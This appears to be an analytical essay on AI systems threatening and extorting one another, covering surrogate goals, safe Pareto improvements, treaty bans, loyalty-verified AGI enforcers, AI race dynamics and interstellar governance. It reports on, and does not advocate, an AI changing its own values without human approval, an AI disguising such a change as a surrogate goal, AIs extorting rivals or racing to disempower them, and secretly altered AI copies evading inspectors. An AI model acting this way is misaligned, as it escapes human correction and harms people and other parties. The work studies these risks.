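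Random games are a poor guide to threats because threats have a particular structure. By Sauerberg and Oesterheld's test, no token game improves on Clifton's threat game, even with payments. In three of that game's four outcomes, the two parties' payoffs already add up to zero, the highest possible total, so any change that helped one party would hurt the other. Those payoffs therefore can't change. A token game must rescale all of a party's payoffs in the same way, so the payoffs from a carried-out threat can't change either.

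Bringing in an outsider can solve this problem. In another scheme from the same paper, the players always take the action with the highest total payoff, and sell an outsider a claim that pays out when their tokens represent a worse result. In Clifton's game, the threatener would therefore never harm anyone. If the threatener's token was a commitment to the threat and the target's token was a refusal, the target would pay the outsider 10 and the threatener would pay 2. An outsider who thought this had a 5 percent chance would pay up to 0.6 for the claim, and the threatener and the target could share the money.

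Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players can pay any amount. A group that faces a loss of 1,000 may own far less than that, so their scheme is least likely to work for the largest threats. A surrogate goal doesn't have this limitation, because designers can make an AI as averse to the harmless substitute as they like. Their scheme also requires the threatener to agree in advance, whereas a target can adopt a surrogate goal by itself.

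### Renegotiating after a failure

Another approach keeps the bargaining the same but changes what happens when it fails. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies computer programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate. In its example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. The first time slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, the third is worth 1 to each, and not meeting is worth nothing. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot, there is no meeting. A renegotiating assistant insists just as firmly, but if this fails, it accepts the third slot as long as the other assistant does too. Agreeing to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one is the same kind of improvement.

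DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to do worse by being willing to renegotiate, provided the player is certain that the others won't punish it for this. But the players still have to choose among improvements, and each may hold out for the one it likes best.

They partly solve this problem by asking what each player would get from the efficient outcome it likes least, which is roughly what it would get by conceding completely. A player can safely agree to a fallback that gives the other side no more than this amount, because the other side then gains nothing by holding out for the fallback instead of conceding. If everyone reasons this way, each player gets at least this amount, which is 1 in the scheduling example. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the players sometimes won't agree on anything better.

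In Clifton's game, the worst efficient outcome for the target is giving in, which gives it −5, and the worst for the threatener is making no threat, which gives it 0. If the parties had some harmless way to give the target −5 and the threatener 0, such as the target destroying a few of its own stars, they could use it in place of the carried-out threat. A target threatened with a loss of 1,000 would then lose only 5 when bargaining failed.

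However, the threatener would now lose nothing when a target refused, so it would gain on average if any targets gave in. Groups that would never have made threats might therefore start making them.

### Why agents might decline

Any scheme that makes conflict less harmful may encourage higher demands, which is why Clippy did not join the procedure with Friendly. DiGiovanni expects agents to join only if doing so doesn't encourage others to raise their demands, and the 2026 agenda gives two ways to make this condition precise.

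*Participation independence* means that an agent makes the same demands as it would have if the other party had not joined the scheme. *Foreknowledge independence* means that it makes the same demands as it would have if it had known in advance that the other party would not join. Suppose an AI demands 60 percent of a resource whether or not its rival joins, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known that the rival would stay out. It satisfies participation independence, since the rival can't get a lower demand by staying out, but it violates foreknowledge independence, because it demanded more in the hope that any conflict would be harmless. If the rival does stay out, a real conflict is more likely than if nobody had thought of the scheme.

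Kovarik's merchants have the same fault. Their caravans resist armed and unarmed bandits equally, but the merchants chose stubborn crews because they expected the bandits to be unarmed.

In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, participation independence is enough if nobody will punish renegotiation. The model also assumes that everyone chooses a program at the same time and can verify how the others' programs would have responded to different ones. DiGiovanni doesn't know how well the results hold without these assumptions. For example, an agent that fears exploitation might avoid looking closely at others, notice only whether they use safe Pareto improvements, and demand more from those that do. That would give others a reason not to use them.

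A surrogate goal might be easier to verify. If an AI has full control of the bargaining, others may only need to check that it really has the goal, instead of working out what it would have demanded without one.

Parties may also want different improvements. Payments make improvements more common, but they also create more disagreement over which one to use. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld allowed payments in token games, the players had a real conflict over this choice in 8.4 percent of all games, compared with 3.2 percent without payments. If the players can't agree on any improvement, they play the original game.

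### How early decisions could rule these schemes out

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any special effort, but worries that people or early AI systems could accidentally prevent this. Conflicts might also start before anyone has put an improvement in place.

Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An AI that already has a surrogate goal has a reason to keep its demands moderate, because it expects a loss if bargaining fails. If its owners fix the demands first, knowing they will add a surrogate goal later, they have less reason to be moderate, and others then have less reason to accept the surrogate. An AI that rushes to commit itself in a commitment race could therefore lose the chance to use a surrogate goal before anyone had considered it.

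An AI could also lose the ability to adopt a surrogate goal. In DiGiovanni's example, developers sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, nobody could give that approval. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached, and thinks the added risk would be small. Some risk would remain, because an AI that wanted to change its values for another reason might try to pass the change off as a surrogate goal.

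### What would settle whether agents adopt them

People have occasionally done something similar. DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, and Baumann wonders whether strong reactions to flag burning could count as a surrogate for concern about a country's success. These examples show that people can treat a symbolic loss as a serious one. To predict whether groups would adopt such a substitute, though, we would need to know how often the losing side accepted the result of single combat when it still had an army.

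Experiments on AI systems could be more informative if they included a threatener. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest comparing how much other agents can extract from a target with surrogate threats and with original ones. Researchers could also let the threatener choose between the two threats and measure how much easier the surrogate has to be before the threatener chooses it. They should use newer models, including some from different developers, since a threatener may more readily trust a target that resembles it.

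Kovarik's objection is also testable. Researchers could ask people to choose an AI representative from several that differ in how often they give in to threats, and tell half of them that a failed threat will do no real damage. If both groups chose similar representatives, owners might be less inclined to choose tougher representatives than he fears. If the group told this chose much tougher ones, surrogate goals would be reliable only where the owners had no chance to adjust their representatives, or where the threatener could see that they hadn't.

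The theoretical question of whether foreknowledge independence is necessary affects what an AI and its developers have to show. If participation independence is enough, the AI mainly has to show that it makes the same demands of those who join and those who don't, which others could check by reading its code. If foreknowledge independence is also necessary, its developers also have to show that they would have built it the same way without any prospect of a harmless failure. They could show this most convincingly by adopting the surrogate goal before anyone had decided what the AI should demand.

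## Whether law or a dominant power could prevent threats

Surrogate goals change only what happens when extortion fails. A law could ban the threats themselves, as states already ban extortion among their own citizens. Future groups might agree on such a ban, or one group might become strong enough to impose it on the rest.

### What a ban would need

A ban needs a definition of a threat that everyone accepts. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) notes that threatening a crime, especially violence, is often a crime itself, and that many legal systems recognise that people sometimes sign contracts under duress. But the threshold is usually high. For example, Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money because he will be sad without it, even if this distresses her. MacAskill thinks existing laws still allow threats that would destroy a great deal of value, which suggests that threats may be very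 hard to define objectively.

Laws against threats are easier to apply when the threatened act is already a crime. If the act is lawful, as some ways of mistreating animals are, a court has to ask why the threatener would do it, and groups that disagree about the baseline will disagree about the answer.

Groups could avoid this problem by banning the harm instead of the threat. A rule against creating suffering minds for any purpose would not require anyone to judge motives, and it would also cover suffering that arises as a by-product. The monument builders could still threaten other things, but those would be less serious on most moral views. The builders might refuse to sign if they used a process that made minds suffer, and paying them to give it up could encourage others to start using such a process.

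A ban also needs some way to detect violations. The target of a threat always knows about it, but the threatener can include silence among its demands. An enforcer would therefore have to watch for preparations. Clifton notes that a country that carefully monitors another is likely to notice if it starts building a doomsday device. But being watched also makes a commitment more useful, as in commitment races.

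The penalty needed to deter threats depends heavily on which act the law punishes. Suppose four in five targets give in, so that with Clifton's payoffs the threatener gains 3.6 per threat on average. If the law punishes only carried-out threats, the penalty applies to one threat in five and has to be above 18 to make threats unprofitable. If the law punishes every threat, a penalty above 3.6 is enough, but it has to be above 36 if the enforcer detects only one threat in ten.

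To prevent threats, an enforcer would have to be stronger than any group making them. Ideally it could step in before the harm began, because later punishment would not undo any suffering. It would also have to resist extortion, since such a group could threaten to create even more suffering if anyone tried to punish it. An enforcer that cared only about upholding the law would not give in, but it might also let a terrible harm go ahead when a small concession would have prevented it.

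### Laws against paying

A law can also forbid targets to give in. If everyone obeys, threateners gain nothing. With Clifton's payoffs, a target facing a binding threat will refuse if the fine for giving in is above 5. If the threatened harm is 1,000 instead, the fine has to be above 995, so fines work best against threats of minor harm.

Making payment impossible avoids this problem. A law could let the authorities freeze the assets of anyone a threatener might demand money from. The freeze would have to cover everyone who could pay. When guerrillas in Argentina got nothing from the government, they turned to corporations instead.

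A freeze on a target's assets is more believable than a promise to refuse, because a frightened target can't lift it alone. Future groups could do something similar by putting their stars under a treaty that blocked any transfer made under threat. This would deter threateners that knew about the treaty and believed it would hold. But a threatener that had already committed itself to carrying out its threat would still do so, and the target could no longer prevent this by handing over its stars. The treaty's administrators would also need a definition of extortion that distinguished it from ordinary trade.

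### Whether groups would agree to a ban and keep it

In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill write that it is not obvious that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be "mutually agreeable and stable", because threats are hard to define objectively. Even with an agreed definition, some groups might refuse to sign a ban or might later break it, and these two problems seem to need different solutions.

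There is a good case that most groups would agree to a ban. Suppose each group is as likely to make threats as to receive them, and one target in five refuses. When a target gives in, the threatener gains what the target loses, so over many threats these gains and losses cancel out for each group. The two groups together still lose 12 whenever a target refuses, which averages 2.4 per threat. If the harm is 1,000, the combined loss averages about 200 per threat. Groups in this position would all do better with a ban.

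The exceptions are groups that expect to make threats and never receive any. A ban deprives them of 3.6 for each threat they would have made. Since targets lose an average of 6 per threat, they could compensate these groups and still be better off. But this would be close to giving in to extortion, and it would give other groups a reason to look dangerous before the negotiations began.

Agreement on preventing threats should be easier early on. MacAskill observes that people don't yet know what they would want after long reflection, which puts them behind a kind of veil of ignorance and may make them more willing to accept a common procedure. Similarly, a group that doesn't know whether it will end up strong or weak has a reason to support a ban on threats that it might later oppose.

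Stability is harder, though AI may help. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely. The founders would build an AGI whose goal was to uphold the constitution, give it control over the police and the army, and store copies of it in many places. As the AGIs doing the daily work learned and changed, the founders' successors could reload the original to check that the working AGIs still had the same goal.

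Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify that all military and police AI systems on both sides were loyal to the treaty. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle, given enough progress in understanding how an AGI works internally, and expects both sides to want some such treaties to avoid the losses from conflict. Such a treaty could include a promise not to make threats.

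Having an AGI enforce a treaty settles the doubt about the treaty's stability only for groups that let others inspect everything they build. A signatory that could hide a single factory might equip an army that was not loyal to the treaty. Groups that formed later would not have signed, and the signatories would have to decide whether to impose the treaty on them by force. An unbreakable treaty could also contain mistakes. If its definition of a threat wrongly covered strikes or boycotts, for example, the AGI would go on suppressing them forever.

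To study part of this question, researchers could have one team secretly alter some copies of an AI system that was supposed to obey a treaty, then measure how often a team of inspectors found the altered copies. A ban can work with imperfect inspection if violators have enough to lose, but inspectors would have to catch nearly every copy that could cause astronomical harm.

### One power or several

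A single group that controlled everything would have no rival to threaten it and nobody to extort. In his agenda, Clifton calls such an outcome preferable at first sight, because conflict is less likely when one actor dominates, "at least after that actor has achieved dominance". But he expects the full answer to be more complicated, since scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which distributions of power are safest. He also raises the concern that policies meant to concentrate AI capabilities could feed an arms race.

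Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively reach the opposite conclusion in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligent AI or several will shape the future. Suppose that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and humans may also be able to join coalitions, as small states do. They accept that humans could become civilian casualties in long wars between AI systems. If such wars were likely enough, gambling on a single AI might be safer.

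Their argument ranks outcomes by whether humans keep some power, but ranking them by the risk of threats gives a different order. Suppose ten AI systems survive, and one shares human values while the other nine are indifferent to suffering. The nine could extort the one that cares by threatening to create suffering. If only one AI survives, it has no rival to threaten or be threatened by, whether or not it cares about suffering. In this example, the outcome with several powers is better for human survival, but it is also the only one in which anyone can carry out a threat.

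A single power could still cause terrible suffering if it were cruel, but that alone doesn't make one power worse than several. If every potential ruler is equally likely to be cruel, the expected share of resources held by cruel rulers is the same whether one ruler holds everything or ten hold a tenth each. A single power is worse if cruel people are more likely to win the contest for power, or if rivals would have restrained them. Forethought suspects that the people most likely to become global dictators are unusually sadistic or psychopathic, and notes that a dictator could avoid ever hearing an opposing argument. A dictator would also end moral trade, and might use each period of secure rule to arrange a longer one.

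The struggle for dominance could itself be a dangerous time for threats. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model it as a race between two AIs. The first prepares an attack that would permanently disempower its rivals, and the second starts later and prepares a defence. The first wins if its attack is ready before the defence is. Suppose an attack takes about 30 days to prepare, the second AI is about 15 days behind, and a defence takes about 3 days. The defence is then ready around day 18, and they calculate that the chance of a single winner is only about 0.3 percent. If an attack takes about 6 days and the second AI is 60 days behind, a single winner is almost certain.

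An AI that is about to lose such a race has a strong reason to make threats. Carrying out a threat normally uses up resources the threatener would rather keep. An AI that expects its rival to take those resources anyway loses nothing by using them first, so any chance that the rival will back down makes the threat worthwhile. Its position resembles that of the declining states in Powell's theory, except that the losing AI may be left with nothing. The leader could reduce the danger by credibly guaranteeing the loser a share of the future, which would also give the loser something to lose by making threats.

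It would be most useful to know how far ahead the leading AI is and whether attack is faster than defence. For computer attacks, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein report that attackers seem to have the advantage when both sides invest little, because defenders are unlikely to have found the same weakness as the attackers. Defenders may do better when both invest a lot, since they can then find and fix most of their weaknesses. A large lead would make the contest short, while a small lead and strong defences would probably leave several powers that had to coexist.

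### Governing settlements across space

In a 2018 article for the magazine Nautilus, Torres, who studies threats to human survival, argues that nobody could govern a civilization spread across many stars, because a government that needs decades to answer a call for help can't keep order. A signal from Earth takes about 20 years to reach the planet Gliese 581 d. A ship that had left Earth in 2018 at a quarter of the speed of light would arrive there in 2098, and news of its arrival would reach Earth in 2118.

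Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, discusses a similar limit based on travel time. Even a ship that somehow went 50 percent faster than light would take about 32 months to reach the nearest star, too slow for one government to rule both places.

Torres doesn't expect deterrence to keep the peace either. Settlers would evolve, or redesign themselves, into many species that barely understood one another. With so many of them, the victim of an attack might not know whom to punish. New weapons have also often appeared before the defences against them, and a civilization might not survive even one attack it couldn't stop. A species that feared a future attack might therefore strike first.

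Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) replies that isolation should make conflict less likely. Groups that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight about, and they seem to have little reason to care what neighbours 200 light-years away are doing. This reply is reasonable for wars over territory but weaker for threats, because a group that wants no mind to suffer anywhere will care about its neighbours' behaviour at any distance.

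Cirkovic (2018) argues in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that defenders of a planetary system would have an overwhelming advantage. An invader would have to send its forces across an enormous distance, while the defenders could concentrate theirs at home and destroy much of what the invader wanted. Settling one of the billions of undefended stars would usually be easier. 80,000 Hours similarly describes the emptiness of space as "a huge asset to any defender", because a beam wide enough to hit scattered targets becomes too weak to do much damage. However, 80,000 Hours considers very fast projectiles more dangerous.

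Cirkovic also thinks Torres treats different distances too similarly. Messages within the solar system take minutes or hours. Delays of years or decades between nearby stars would be comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people lived much longer. Only delays of thousands of years or more would have some of the consequences Torres fears. Gottlieb's limit is much stricter, and the difference partly depends on how quickly a government has to respond. A response that takes decades may be fast enough to settle a boundary dispute but too slow to stop a threat someone has begun to carry out.

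Easy defence would make conquest harder, but it would also make a ban on threats harder to enforce. A group that threatens to create suffering minds can create them on its own planets without invading anyone, and only its demand has to cross space. If well-defended systems can't be invaded, nobody can stop it. The target's stars would be equally safe from seizure, so the group could get them only if the target gave in.

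Torres's problem of identifying the attacker is less serious for extortion than for surprise attacks. An extortionist has to say what it wants and who should receive it, which makes it hard to stay anonymous while taking possession of a star. Other groups would know whom to punish, and could refuse to trade with the extortionist even if they couldn't attack it. But losing trade would do little to deter a group that wanted only its neighbours' stars.

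If every settlement ship carried a copy of the AGI that upheld the treaty, the copy could stop a violation at once, without crossing space or waiting for instructions. Cirkovic warns about such plans, arguing that forced uniformity has caused many of history's worst atrocities and that suppressing diversity might create more suffering than it prevented. A treaty that banned only a few extreme harms would leave settlers much freer than a common government would, though its enforcers would still need the power to overrule them.

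The enforcers would have to be aboard from the start, and there may be little time to prepare them. Forethought estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to every galaxy outside it, would probably take no more energy than the Sun produces in minutes or hours. Settlement could therefore begin soon after AI started to speed up technological progress. If people can verify an AI's loyalty before settlement begins, they can require departing settlers to take a verified enforcer. If they learn to do this only later, and settled systems are as easy to defend as Cirkovic expects, they will be able to inspect the earliest settlements only with the settlers' consent.
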